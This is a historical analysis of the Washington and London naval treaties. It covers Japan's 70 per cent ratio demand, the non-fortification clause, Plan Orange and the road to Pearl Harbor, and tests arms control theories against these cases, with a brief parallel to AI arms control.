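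At Geneva in 1927, Japan's chief delegates, Admiral Saito Makoto and the diplomat Ishii Kikujiro, treated 70 per cent as a guide for negotiation. With the British they drafted a compromise that gave Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, or 68.7 per cent of these ships combined. By the planners' arithmetic, 65 per cent would have given the Americans a lead of 54 per cent, only slightly above the threshold. Osumi Mineo, the Vice-Minister of the Navy and an ally of Kato Kanji, rejected the compromise. He warned that a figure below 70 per cent would cause lasting public resentment and destroy the navy's morale. The conference then failed because Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers, so Japan's refusal did not become public.

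The best argument against the hard-liners came from inside the navy. In September 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo reported that the Washington Treaty was on the whole good for Japan. It reasoned that Britain and the United States had much greater industrial strength, so it was better to hold them to 10:10:6 than to leave them free to build. But the committee also called a 70 per cent ratio in smaller warships necessary for Japan's "very existence". Officers who supported the treaty and accepted its capital-ship ratio thus also believed in the 70 per cent doctrine, which is strong evidence that the doctrine was about more than pride.

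By then Kato Kanji, soon to head the Naval General Staff, had decided that even 70 per cent was too little. A staff study of late 1929 supported this view on technical grounds, arguing that the new 10,000-ton cruisers could travel far enough to link American outposts across the Pacific, which reduced the protection that distance gave Japan. If an American fleet lost less strength on the voyage, the old ratio would protect Japan less.

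The London conference of 1930 provides a rough test of the two motives, security and prestige. Under a compromise between Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan received 69.75 per cent of the American total in smaller warships, almost exactly the figure it had demanded. Its allowance in heavy cruisers was only 60 per cent, but the United States promised to delay three of its own, which kept Japan slightly above 70 per cent until 1936. Japan also received full equality in submarines, which should have pleased an officer concerned mainly with national standing. But the naval staff hated the submarine clause because it wanted 78,000 tons, about 50 per cent more than the treaty allowed, to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. Sakonji Seizo, the chief naval adviser and a supporter of limitation, also objected, saying that Japan had gained an overall percentage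 and lost the ships that mattered.

Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, was even angrier. When a Finance Ministry official mentioned the cost of competition, Yamamoto threatened to hit him. Historians had often counted Yamamoto among the treaty's supporters, and Asada thinks his conduct in London should change that view.

Other evidence from the same weeks points to prestige. On 5 February 1930 Kato Kanji wrote to Admiral Abo in London that the issue was "no longer our naval power per se but our national prestige and credibility". He went on to ask Abo for "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression", which would rouse the public and force the government to take a harder line. The letter therefore does not settle whether prestige was his main concern, since he may have felt the humiliation sincerely but also knew it was useful.

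### The demand for equality

By 1934 Japan was asking for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. Its government proposed, roughly, that the others cut their fleets to Japan's level, in which case Japan would have given up nothing by accepting formal equality. In October, Matsudaira, by then ambassador in London, also ruled out any promise to stay below a common maximum, because the Japanese public would see it as the old ratio in disguise. A country worried only about its defences might have accepted a smaller American fleet however it was arranged. He objected to an agreement that looked unequal, although refusing to make the promise also left Japan free to build.

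Zimm calculates that by 1936 the balance had shifted in Japan's favour, with the American and Japanese fleets close to 10:7 in overall tonnage, because the United States was short of smaller warships. Japan therefore left the treaty system at about the relative strength its planners had said they needed. Fear for the future partly explains this decision, since Japan's share would fall as the Americans built new ships under the Vinson-Trammell Act. But the Nomura committee had warned that leaving would also remove the limits on the United States, which had a far larger economy.

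A U.S. Naval Institute article on the 1935-36 conference reports that American and British leaders expected to win any naval race that followed. The *Washington Post* found "no cause for excitement". Japan had demanded parity, which it could not afford to maintain if the others chose to build. That demand is easier to explain by pride, or by the navy's internal politics, than by calculations based on the 10:7 ratio.

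A 70 per cent ratio at Washington would probably not have prevented the break. It would have satisfied men like Nomura and made it easier for them to defend the treaty. But Kato Kanji had called that figure a concession in 1921, thought it insufficient by 1929, and rejected almost 70 per cent in 1930.

### Ward and Mukherjee on status

Political scientists have used Japan as a leading case of a rising power that turned against an international order because the order denied it respect. In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), Steven Ward calls the crucial condition "status immobility", the belief that the established powers will never grant a country the rank it deserves, whatever it does. He distinguishes demanding a larger share within the existing rules from trying to overthrow them. Once belief in status immobility spreads at home, moderates find it harder to defend cooperation.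 They may then change their minds, give way to keep office, or lose power to hard-liners. If Ward is right, a treaty that formally put China second in AI could provoke the same reaction.

Japan had reasons to believe in such a barrier. In 1919 the Paris Peace Conference rejected Japan's proposal to add a racial equality clause to the Covenant of the League of Nations, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. In November 1934 Matsudaira told an American delegate that the immigration law was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the naval ratio. President Roosevelt dismissed this as "a smoke screen". He had some reason for doubt, since Matsudaira had negotiated an unequal ratio four years earlier.

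The main difficulty for Ward's argument is timing. The two clearest racial insults came in 1919 and 1924, yet Japan signed the treaties of 1922 and 1930 and attended the conference held between them. Oh bases his criticism on this timing. Protests broke out across Japan after the 1924 law, but Foreign Minister Shidehara declined to press the matter because a protest would not change American minds. Ward can reply that resentment builds up and does harm when a crisis gives hard-liners an opportunity. That is plausible, but it makes the crisis at least as important as the insults, and Ward accepts that the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria had largely separate causes.

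In *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019), contributors disagreed about Ward's evidence. Anne Clunan thought Ward had tested the rival explanations carefully. Kanti Bajpai counted fewer than twenty primary sources in the bibliography for all the book's cases and wanted more direct evidence of what Japanese leaders felt. He also noticed that Ward casts doubt on material motives at the start of each case but admits their importance by the end. The documents in Asada's chapter provide some of the direct evidence Bajpai wanted. They leave no doubt that some officers felt humiliated, but they don't show how much those feelings mattered compared with fear, money or ambition.

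Rohan Mukherjee's chapter *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period*, in *Ascending Order* (2022), follows Japan's concern with status from the late nineteenth century to the Washington Treaty and beyond. As Oh summarises Mukherjee's theory, a rising power will give up material interests to join the leading group if an international institution is open to it and has fair procedures, but will challenge an institution that is closed and unfair. The theory fits 1921 well. Japan's delegates reported that the Americans had tried not to hurt their feelings, and that Hughes had respected Japan's position as far as he could.

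The theory fits the later 1920s less well. Mukherjee sees Japanese policy shifting after 1922 and again after 1924, as the system became less open and then less fair. Oh objects that the conferences of 1927 and 1930 treated Japan much as the first one had, and that Japan remained willing to negotiate at both. Mukherjee also reads Japan's investment in better ships, and in types the treaty left unrestricted, as a response to its lower standing. But every major navy, including those with the highest ratios, built cruisers, which were one of those types, so Japan's investment is weak evidence of resentment over status.

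Oh himself argues that Japan accepted smaller forces because restraint won it a place among the "civilised" powers. He says civilian and naval leaders agreed on this bargain until the Depression destroyed their support. He is right that the search for status can favour a treaty as well as undermine one. But there is less evidence of this agreement within the navy, whose staff had planned since 1923 for a war it considered inevitable and whose Vice-Minister overruled the delegates in 1927. Kato Tomosaburo also had good financial reasons to sign, apart from any concern for Japan's standing.

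### The Depression, China and the navy's factions

Public opinion had not yet turned against limitation in 1930. On 19 June a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered the delegates returning from London, and most of the press supported them. Two years later, many Japanese regarded the young officers who had murdered Prime Minister Inukai as heroes, and the courts gave them light sentences. The ratio did not change in between, so it can't by itself explain the shift in public opinion.

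The Depression is one cause that did arise in the interval. The Hamaguchi government, which signed the London Treaty, had also cut spending and returned Japan to the gold standard in 1930. When the economy collapsed, the public blamed all these policies, and naval limitation lost the ministers who had defended it. According to figures that Oh quotes, Japan had cut military spending from 47.8 per cent of the national budget in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930, so officers could also present themselves as victims of the discredited policy.

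The army changed Japan's foreign policy without waiting for the navy when it invaded Manchuria in September 1931. The invasion made conflict with the United States more likely and an American fleet more dangerous. Even the moderate Nomura committee had described the Japanese navy as a "silent power" that would deter the United States from obstructing Japan in China. Anyone who wanted Japan to act freely there had a practical reason to want a larger fleet, whether or not they found the unequal ratio insulting. Ward connects Japan's departure from the League of Nations to racial discrimination, but Oh, citing the historian Kato Yoko, points out that Japanese leaders did not make the final decision to leave until the army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe in February 1933 and they expected sanctions.

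The murder of Inukai strengthened the Naval General Staff, because its leaders could argue that the angry young officers needed placating. Osumi became Navy Minister in 1933 and forced out the senior men who had supported limitation, including Sakonji, Yamanashi Katsunoshin and Hori Teikichi. Asada quotes Saito Makoto, by then Prime Minister, tracing the turmoil to Kato Kanji's hostility to Kato Tomosaburo's policy at Washington. The victory of the faction opposed to limitation is the most direct cause of the notice Japan gave in 1934. The Depression and the army gave the faction its opportunity. Opposition to the ratio had united its members for twelve years, and humiliation was the part of their case the public could understand without studying fleet tactics.

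### France and parity with Italy

France had more reason than Japan to complain about its ratio. The Washington Treaty gave it the same capital-ship ceiling as Italy, a third of the British and American figure. French delegates had asked for twice as much, arguing that France had to defend an Atlantic coast and a large overseas empire as well as the Mediterranean, while Italy could keep its whole fleet in one sea. Prime Minister Aristide Briand accepted the capital-ship limit after Hughes appealed to him directly, but refused the same proportions for cruisers and submarines.

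The resentment lasted, and at London in 1930 Italy demanded equality in the smaller ships too. France refused, and both countries stayed outside the quotas. But France did not leave the Washington Treaty or fight Italy over the size of their fleets. It waited until 1932 to begin a new battleship, five years after the treaty first allowed one, and did so mainly in response to Germany. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when the German army had already all but defeated the French.

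Several differences help to explain the outcome. France feared Germany on land far more than Italy at sea, and it needed British goodwill. It could build as many smaller warships as it wanted. It had no army starting wars that ministers had not approved, and no naval faction able to purge its opponents. In Japan, the people who felt most insulted by the ratio gained control of the navy. The comparison is imperfect because France resented a weaker neighbour being raised to its level, while Japan resented its own inferiority and associated it with race. Still, the French case counts against the idea that an unequal or unwelcome ratio is enough to make a country abandon a treaty.

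## War plans and the campaigns of 1941-42 as evidence on the road to the Pacific war

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Malaya on 7 and 8 December 1941, almost five years after the naval limits expired. Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral who wrote a widely read history of the American navy in the war, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless and for the American lives lost recovering them. Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that many Japanese concluded the opposite after their defeat. They thought Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. To judge between these verdicts, we need to know how the treaties affected American plans, Japanese decisions and the fighting.

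### The non-fortification clause

Article XIX barred governments from building new bases or fortifications, strengthening coast defences, or expanding warship repair and maintenance facilities on the islands it covered. They could still replace worn-out guns and equipment. The table follows the treaty text in the conference papers of Harding and Hughes.

| Power | Covered by the freeze | Exempt |
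|---|---|---|
| United States | The Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and other Pacific islands, including any acquired later | Hawaii; islands next to the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| Britain | Hong Kong; Pacific islands east of 110 degrees east, including any acquired later | Singapore, which lies west of that line; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; islands next to Canada |
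| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoo (Ryukyu) islands, Formosa, the Pescadores and any islands acquired later | The main home islands |

Japan also ruled the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands, which lay across the American route to the Philippines. It held these former German colonies under a League of Nations mandate that separately barred it from building bases there.

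The ban on repair facilities hurt the United States most. Its nearest base able to support a battle fleet was in Hawaii, about 4,800 nautical miles from Manila. The American navy's rule of thumb was that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it sailed from its base. By that rule, ten battleships arriving off Manila from Hawaii would have the strength of about five, while ten from a full base at Guam, 1,500 miles away, would have the strength of eight or nine. The rule is crude, but it suggests that a base at Guam was worth at least three battleships in every ten. Raising Japan's ratio from 60 to 70 per cent would have given Japan only one more battleship for every ten American ones.

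This helps explain why Kato Tomosaburo accepted the lower ratio in return for the clause. According to Dingman, Kato could expect that the freeze would make it very hard for the Japanese, American and British fleets to reach one another, and that if the Americans came anyway, they would arrive weaker.

Hughes agreed because he thought he was giving up very little. According to The National Interest, he believed Congress would refuse to pay for major bases at Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime. Britain kept the right to build at Singapore, where it planned to send its main fleet if Japan threatened its Asian colonies. Overall, the agreement left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. The Americans were determined to concede no more, and at Geneva in 1927 they worried that Japan would try to extend the freeze to Hawaii and the Panama Canal.

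### Whether Congress would have paid for the bases

Hughes's forecast has good support from the years before the treaty. The United States took the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898, and by 1921 it had built no base in either that could maintain a battle fleet. Congress was also cutting the navy's budget when the conference met.

The clause lapsed at the end of 1936, so the years that followed offer a second check. In 1939 the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to spend about $5 million on the harbour at Guam. Some opponents argued that a base so close to Japan would provoke the Japanese. Congress had less reason to invest in the Philippines, because in 1934 it had promised the islands independence.

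The United States began serious work on its Pacific bases late. The chronology in *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history that former Japanese officers prepared for the U.S. Army, records that the House passed a $1.5 billion bill to strengthen those bases in March 1941. That October, Japanese planners counted five air bases under construction in the Philippines.

Guam would probably have remained weak even without Article XIX, judging by how Congress acted before and after the freeze. But the evidence from 1939 is less direct than it looks. After a ban of almost fifteen years, the navy had to ask for a new base when relations with Japan were already bad. The fear of provoking Japan would have carried less weight in 1922, so the United States could conceivably have begun a modest base in the 1920s.

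Japan accepted 60 per cent because of Article XIX, so without the clause, a fortified Guam would have come with either a larger Japanese fleet or no agreement. The claim that the clause lost the Philippines is weak for this reason, and because Congress's record indicates that the United States probably would not have fortified the islands anyway.

### Plan Orange and Kuehn's case for the treaty fleet

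American officers still had to plan for a war in the western Pacific. Plan Orange, their plan for fighting Japan, required the fleet to cross the ocean, recover the Philippines and cut Japan off from its supplies. Without bases on the way, the navy had to take islands from Japan or bring its own repair docks, fuel and stores.

John Kuehn, a military historian, argues that this problem improved the navy. In an interview, he summarises the case he makes in his book *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), which mainly concerns the General Board, the body with the most say over ship design. In Kuehn's account, Article XIX pushed the board towards a fleet that could fight its way across the Pacific with almost no land bases.

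There is good documentary evidence that the board designed ships with the treaty in mind. In 1922 it wrote the first "U.S. Naval Policy", which explained how the new limits should shape each part of the fleet. The navy distributed it throughout the fleet, and the board meant it to last ten years, with annual reviews. In 1925 the Chief of Naval Operations, Edward Eberle, recommended modernised battleships, submarines with longer range, more carrier aircraft and 10,000-ton cruisers to compensate for the missing bases. President Coolidge made the navy choose among these, and Congress authorised eight of the cruisers but at first paid for only two.

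Kuehn follows three projects closely. The navy rebuilt its old battleships under the treaty's rules on modernisation. It planned mobile bases, including floating dry docks that could lift a damaged warship out of the water far from any port. These docks became a favourite project of the board. The navy also designed a flying-deck cruiser, which had a flight deck for aircraft, but never built one. Kuehn also credits the board's submarine work with leading to the *Gato* class, which sank much of Japan's shipping during the war.

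Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation* under the same title, thinks Kuehn proves his case "hands down". He adds that the halt to battleship building moved money and attention to submarines and carriers, which had more room to improve. He also finds that tight budgets helped, because officers who could not count on having a larger fleet than their enemy had to take new ideas seriously. His main complaint is that the book spends too long on the flying-deck cruiser.

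The argument accounts for the fleet's design better than for the American victory. Kuehn himself says that the treaty years produced the blueprint for the later fleet, "if not most of the ships and systems". Congress paid for most of those ships from 1940, after the limits had ended. The navy would have lost without that money, however good its designs, and American industry might have made up for worse ones.

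The effect of Article XIX is also hard to separate from that of distance. The Philippines were thousands of miles from California whatever the treaty allowed, and planners had to consider that Japan might capture Guam at the start of a war. The navy would have needed long-range ships and some mobile bases in any case. The freeze probably made that need more urgent, because nobody could promise a future dockyard at Manila instead.

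The British and Japanese navies are a useful comparison because the same treaty bound them. Britain kept Singapore, and Dingman reports that the treaty reinforced the conservatism of its admirals, who relied too much on battleships and that one base. Japan, which expected to fight near home, spent heavily on the *Yamato* class and neglected the defence of its merchant ships against submarines. So the American navy, which lost the most from Article XIX, adapted best, which is consistent with Kuehn's argument. But three navies are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Pearlman describes the American board as collegial and open to ideas from junior officers, while the other two navies were hierarchical and divided into factions. That openness may have mattered more than the treaty.

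Losing the bases also hurt the United States. A 2018 National Defense University Press review of one of Kuehn's later books concludes that the freeze "robbed the U.S. fleet of vital infrastructure" for a long Pacific war. Better ships made up for some of this loss, but it was still a disadvantage. The claim that the freeze influenced American ship design is well supported, while the claim that it helped win the war is plausible but much less certain.

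### What the fighting of 1941-42 can prove

Several places that Article XIX had covered fell to Japan within six months, but so did the most important British base that it exempted.

| Place | Position under Article XIX until 1936 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guam | Frozen | Fell on 10 December 1941 |
| Hong Kong | Frozen | Fell on 25 December 1941 |
| Singapore | Exempt | Fell on 15 February 1942 |
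| Corregidor, in Manila Bay | Frozen, with older fortifications | Fell on 6 May 1942 |
| Pearl Harbor, Hawaii | Exempt | Attacked on 7 December 1941 but stayed in use |

Singapore weakens Morison's case. Britain had built a large naval base there but had too few ships and modern aircraft to defend it. On 10 December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*, the two capital ships Britain had sent. A fortified Guam would also have needed a fleet and aircraft, and without them the fortifications might only have delayed its capture. Corregidor held out longer than Singapore even though the treaty had prevented the United States from strengthening it.

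The battles are also evidence about the value of what the treaty limited. At Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships in port, which casts doubt on the idea that a few more American battleships would have changed the first months of the war. At Midway in June 1942, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost one. Midway supports Kuehn on the importance of carriers, but less so on independence from bases. The *Yorktown*, one of the three American carriers there, had suffered bomb damage a month earlier. The dockyard at Pearl Harbor repaired it in about three days, so Hughes had been right to insist that Hawaii stay outside the freeze.

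Floating docks and large supply fleets became important from late 1943, when the American advance across the central Pacific began. The campaigns of 1941-42 therefore cannot settle Kuehn's argument about these docks and fleets.

Battles can show how ships and bases performed, and they can disprove claims that a particular weapon was useless or fortress safe. They cannot show what a government would have built without a treaty, or whether it would have gone to war. Chance and skill also affect the result. American codebreakers had learned much of the Japanese plan before Midway, for example, and an American defeat there would have made the same ships look like poor investments.

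Nobody at the Washington conference could have known how good carriers would be twenty years later. The treaty classed every carrier existing or under construction in November 1921 as "experimental". The delegates therefore deserve no credit for carrier victories and little blame for concentrating on battleships.

### The window of 1941

Some critics blame the treaties for the timing of the war as well as for the losses at its start. They argue that the limits and the habits that came with them delayed British and American rearmament, and that the United States then ordered an enormous fleet. In 1941 Japan had an advantage that it would soon lose. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, write that Japan's leaders took this "window of opportunity" before the new American fleet could surpass theirs.

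Maurer and Maurer add that Roosevelt at first confirmed Japanese doubts about American will. They say he kept showing restraint after Japan walked out of the London conference in 1936 because he hoped to draw it back into talks. Roosevelt was reluctant to exceed the old limits, but he had been building the navy up to them since 1933.

The Japanese papers of 1941 give the window argument its best support. On 6 September, Japan's leaders met before the Emperor and adopted an outline of national policy. According to *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a summary by Japan's archive centre for Asian historical records (JACAR), Japan would decide to fight if diplomacy had not met its demands by early October, and would finish preparing for war by the end of that month. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* puts both deadlines in early October and describes Japan as "determined to face a war".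 Another translation, *Lines of Action in the Execution of Japan's National Policy*, uses the phrase "under the resolve to risk a war", which leaves more room for a settlement.

Admiral Nagano Osami spoke for the navy in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, warning that by the second half of 1942 American preparations would be so advanced that Japan would find them difficult to oppose. Costlow quotes a Japanese government document from the same month, which similarly predicted that the American navy would overtake Japan's "after next autumn" and eventually force Japan to surrender without a fight.

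When General Tojo Hideki became Prime Minister in October, the government set aside the September decision and ordered a new study of whether to fight. The surviving version, *Conclusions Reached After Study*, is incomplete, but its section on timing is detailed. The planners thought waiting until March 1942 might help diplomatically, since Germany was tying down the Soviet Union and Britain, but would make an offensive "absolutely impossible". American, British and Dutch air strength in the region had grown by just over 10 per cent in two months. Troops in the Philippines and Malaya were increasing by about 4,000 a month, and new air bases would be ready early in 1942. The planners recommended war by early December.

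The window therefore had more than one cause. Warships that the United States had ordered in 1940 could not change the balance much between December and March, but aircraft and troops could. The new American fleet gave Japan a reason not to wait for years, while reinforcements in the Philippines and Malaya made even a few months' delay a risk. That makes a link to Article XIX possible, since Japan would have had less to gain from a quick attack if the Philippines had already been strong in 1941. But the United States had been free to strengthen the islands since 1937.

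Nagano was also less confident than the phrase "window of opportunity" implies. He told the conference that Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will to fight. He hoped that the American fleet would advance early to a decisive battle, which Japan could fight with help from land-based aircraft, but he expected a long war. Without forward bases, the American navy was less able to make that early advance, so Article XIX partly worked against Japan's own plan.

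The documents are therefore good evidence that a worsening balance influenced Japan's choice, but weaker evidence against the treaties. Britain and the United States were short of ships in 1941 mainly for reasons other than treaty limits. The exceptions were British battleships and the factories that armed them. Costlow accepts that arms control "did not directly cause deterrence failure" but argues that it helped create the conditions for it. That claim is defensible if it means that arms control made a modest contribution.

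### Pelz and the race after the limits

Pelz (1974), in *Race to Pearl Harbor*, treats the end of naval limitation as the turning point. He starts with Japan's decision to leave the treaty system, then turns to American policy, Britain's dilemma and the naval race. Dingman summarises him as arguing that the failure of the London conference of 1935-36 began a race that led to Pearl Harbor.

Pelz and Costlow both connect shipbuilding with the attack, but Costlow blames the democracies for keeping to the limits too long, while Pelz blames the breakdown of the limits for starting the competition that made Japan fear it would fall behind. Japan had chosen that competition despite the Nomura committee's 1928 warning.

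The date of the failure fits Pelz's account, but the pace of the naval race fits it less well. Congress authorised a fleet larger than the treaty limits in 1938 and made its largest increase only in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France. If Germany had not won in Europe, the United States might have built more slowly, and Japan's advantage would have lasted longer. A naval race between two countries cannot explain the speed of American building after 1940. Pelz's claim explains moderately well why Japan felt pressed for time, but less well why it wanted to expand southwards.

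### Oil and the German victories of 1940

Germany's defeat of the Netherlands and France in May and June 1940 left their colonies in South-East Asia with little protection, and Britain needed most of its fleet in Europe. In July a new Japanese government adopted a policy of settling the war in China and dealing with the "southern area", and in September it signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. The German victories gave Japan an opportunity in the south, but they also persuaded Congress to order the fleet that would end that opportunity.

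In July 1941 Japanese forces moved into southern French Indochina. The United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and the Dutch East Indies followed the next day. By August Japan could no longer buy the American oil on which its navy depended. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* reports that Japanese leaders had put the chance of such a cutoff at fifty-fifty or lower, so they did not knowingly choose an embargo when they moved.

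The timing suggests that oil mattered more than American shipbuilding in the final decision. Congress passed the largest naval programme in July 1940, but Japan did not set a deadline for war until 1941, six weeks after the freeze. Nagano mentioned the daily loss of oil before he mentioned American preparations. With its fuel stocks falling, the Japanese fleet would have faced a deadline even if the United States had ordered no new ships.

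Japan had planned to move south before the embargo. *Japanese Imperial Policy*, a decision of 2 July, already provided for war preparations against Britain and the United States if diplomacy in the region failed. Prologue Magazine, published by the American National Archives, rejects the claim that Roosevelt pushed Japan into war. It argues that Japan's high command wanted to seize South-East Asia's resources by a pre-emptive strike, and that Roosevelt could find no workable way to stop it. The embargo is a strong explanation for when the war began, but Japan's reason for being in Indochina predates it.

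### The China question

Japan was already at war in China, and its demands of September 1941 show how much that war mattered. The table lists those demands beside the agreements made at Washington.

| Japan's minimum demands, September 1941 | Washington agreement on the same subject |
|---|---|
| No American or British interference in Japan's settlement with China; an end to aid for Chiang Kai-shek's Chinese government; closure of its supply road through Burma | The Nine-Power Treaty, which promised respect for China's independence |
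| No new military concessions in Thailand, the Dutch East Indies, China or the Soviet Far East; no strengthening of American and British military facilities in the Far East | Article XIX, for some of the American and British facilities |
| Restored trade and help in obtaining essential goods | No promise to supply Japan |

None of Japan's demands concerned the size of the American or British fleet. The second demand would have restored something close to Article XIX, which Japan had lost by ending the Washington Treaty. In return, Japan offered to respect the neutrality of the Philippines, not to attack any neighbouring country except China from Indochina, and to leave Indochina after a peace settlement.

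Goldstein and Maurer write that Japan's security depended on both the naval balance and the resolution of its claims on the Asian mainland. If so, the naval limits could not keep the peace for long while the dispute over China was unsettled. The Nine-Power Treaty did not settle that dispute, because China was in the middle of a revolution and the treaty committed nobody to defend China. The treaty failed when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, while the naval limits were still in force.

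The China explanation is strong because the documents support most of its steps. Japan could not defeat Chiang's government, and on 2 July 1941 it decided to put pressure on him "from the Southern approaches", so the advance into South-East Asia was partly a way to finish the war in China. The move into Indochina led to the embargo. Japan then needed oil from either the United States or the Dutch East Indies, and the United States would not restore trade while Japanese troops stayed in China. Ambassador Nomura Kichisaburo, who had chaired the 1928 committee, reported from Washington that the stationing of those troops was the most important unresolved issue.

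Japan's war in China does not fully explain the Pacific war. The United States did not fight to save Manchuria, and it traded with Japan for years after full-scale war began in China in 1937. Without the German victories, Japan would have faced stronger defenders in South-East Asia and might have continued a long war in China without attacking anyone else. The Japanese navy also had its own reasons for planning a war against the United States, and had been planning one since before the naval treaties.

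A defender of the window argument can reply that a stronger American fleet might have stopped Japan in China much earlier. Article XIX did make American intervention there harder. But President Hoover did not want to intervene in 1931, and more ships or a base at Guam would not have changed that. The naval treaties also offered no way to settle the dispute over China once the Nine-Power Treaty had failed.

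On 26 November 1941 the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, gave Japan's ambassadors proposals that included withdrawal from China and Indochina. Japanese leaders studied them the next day and concluded that war was inevitable.

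## Theories of arms control tested on the naval treaties

Japan and the United States kept to limits on their battle fleets for almost fifteen years while their admirals planned to fight each other. Arms control theorists explain this in several ways. Realists think the treaties recorded cuts that were coming anyway, and institutionalists think agreed rules changed what governments expected of one another. Others point to the outlook naval officers shared, or to how easily spies could count battleships. All these explanations fit the 1922 agreement, so the better tests are the talks that failed and the weapons the powers left unlimited.

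### The realist case that limits come when nobody needs them

Realists hold that states compete for security because no higher authority can protect them or enforce their promises. The strategist Colin Gray concluded in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that rivals who might go to war have the most to gain from limits, but their hostility prevents them from agreeing. Countries on good terms, he argued, can agree easily but hardly need to.

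Bruce Berkowitz made a similar argument about the Washington Treaty in his book *Calculated Risks*. He thought domestic politics in each country ruled out heavy spending on battleships, so limits would have come without a formal agreement. John Maurer, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's volume, quotes Berkowitz's conclusion that the treaty "may have been, in reality, irrelevant".

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre survey past agreements and find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments have mostly given up chemical weapons, for example, but not nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but are far more useful to the states that own them.

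The 1922 treaty fits that rule poorly, because naval officers thought capital ships were their most valuable weapons. Vice-Admiral Brock, the deputy chief of the British Naval Staff, wrote of a possible war with the United States: "give the Americans capital ships and give us none, America will defeat Great Britain". Aircraft later made battleships less important, but the governments that signed the treaty did not know this would happen.

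Gray's paradox describes the end of the treaty system better than its beginning. Britain and the United States, which were unlikely to fight, reached agreement, while Japan left as its quarrel with both grew worse. But the United States and Japan already regarded each other as likely enemies in 1921, and they still reached agreement. A realist can answer that the limits were fairly safe because neither could reach the other's home waters in strength. That is true, but the treaty itself created some of this safety through Article XIX.

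The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which cites Gray, adds that American governments protect the negotiating process by overlooking violations and honouring agreements that their opponents have abandoned. Roosevelt's hopes for further cuts in the mid-1930s fit this description, but Japan's conduct fits it less well because its known breaches were small and it announced that it was leaving.

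### Maurer's case that agreement was not inevitable

In his reply, Maurer argues that Berkowitz projected the Soviet-American talks of the 1970s and 1980s back onto the 1920s. He first points out that earlier attempts at a naval settlement had failed. Lloyd George's bargaining at Paris in 1919 produced nothing, and neither did Lord Grey's mission to Washington later that year, although a naval settlement was one of its main aims. The British and American governments were already cutting their spending by then, so the wish to save money was not enough to produce a treaty.

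The three navies also expected any agreement to let them go on building. The American General Board insisted on completing the 1916 programme. Admiral Beatty thought the Harding administration could hardly stop work on ships already laid down, and the British government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve. Japanese naval leaders prepared options ranging from the full eight-eight programme, through versions with only four or six battle cruisers, to a freeze at existing strength. They would accept any of these if Japan had 70 per cent of the American total.

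Maurer therefore thinks the most likely result was a "managed build-up", an agreement that capped new construction at a high level. The SALT agreements of the 1970s were of this kind and left room for many new nuclear weapons. He accepts that some kind of naval agreement was probable by the summer of 1921, but argues that nothing made cuts as deep as Hughes's probable.

This is strong evidence of what officers expected but weaker evidence of what would have happened. Berkowitz's argument was about legislatures, and the General Board's insistence on sixteen ships did not mean Congress would pay for them. The Japanese list also included a freeze, so at least one navy had considered an outcome close to what actually happened.

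Maurer's argument about timing is harder to answer. He estimates that American yards could have finished the battleships *Colorado*, *Washington* and *West Virginia* within eighteen months. Japan planned to complete the *Tosa* and the *Kaga* in 1922 and had begun two battle cruisers. Governments find it hard to destroy a ship that the public has nearly finished paying for. The *Mutsu* had already caused this problem at the Washington conference, and a year later several ships might have caused it.

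Even so, a country could still scrap a ship that was well advanced, as the United States showed by giving up the *Washington*, one of its three ships closest to completion. Maurer also admits that the pace of construction depended on money. His argument is good evidence that delay would have made a deal harder, but it does not establish that a deal would have become impossible.

Maurer also treats Lloyd George's absence from the Washington Conference as a sign that success looked unlikely. Churchill urged him to go, and the ambassador in Washington cabled that his presence for a few days might "make all the difference between success and failure". Frances Stevenson, Lloyd George's secretary and mistress, wrote in her diary that he loathed the idea. Maurer reasons that a politician so fond of attention would have attended a conference he expected to succeed. But Lloyd George was also negotiating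 over Ireland, which was reason enough to stay at home.

### Harding's threat and Dingman's account of domestic politics

Harding had campaigned as a supporter of a large navy. In December 1920, as President-elect, he called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine". About a month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that he would talk to the other powers "sweetly and patiently" at first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

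Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, dined with Harding on 12 October 1921 and wrote in his diary that the President felt strongly about building the six battle cruisers of the 1916 programme. Harding also wanted an opening offer generous enough to satisfy American voters. Lodge did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept it, and he expected them to be blamed for refusing. Harding told Hughes and the Secretary of the Navy that if they refused, Congress would support the administration's plans.

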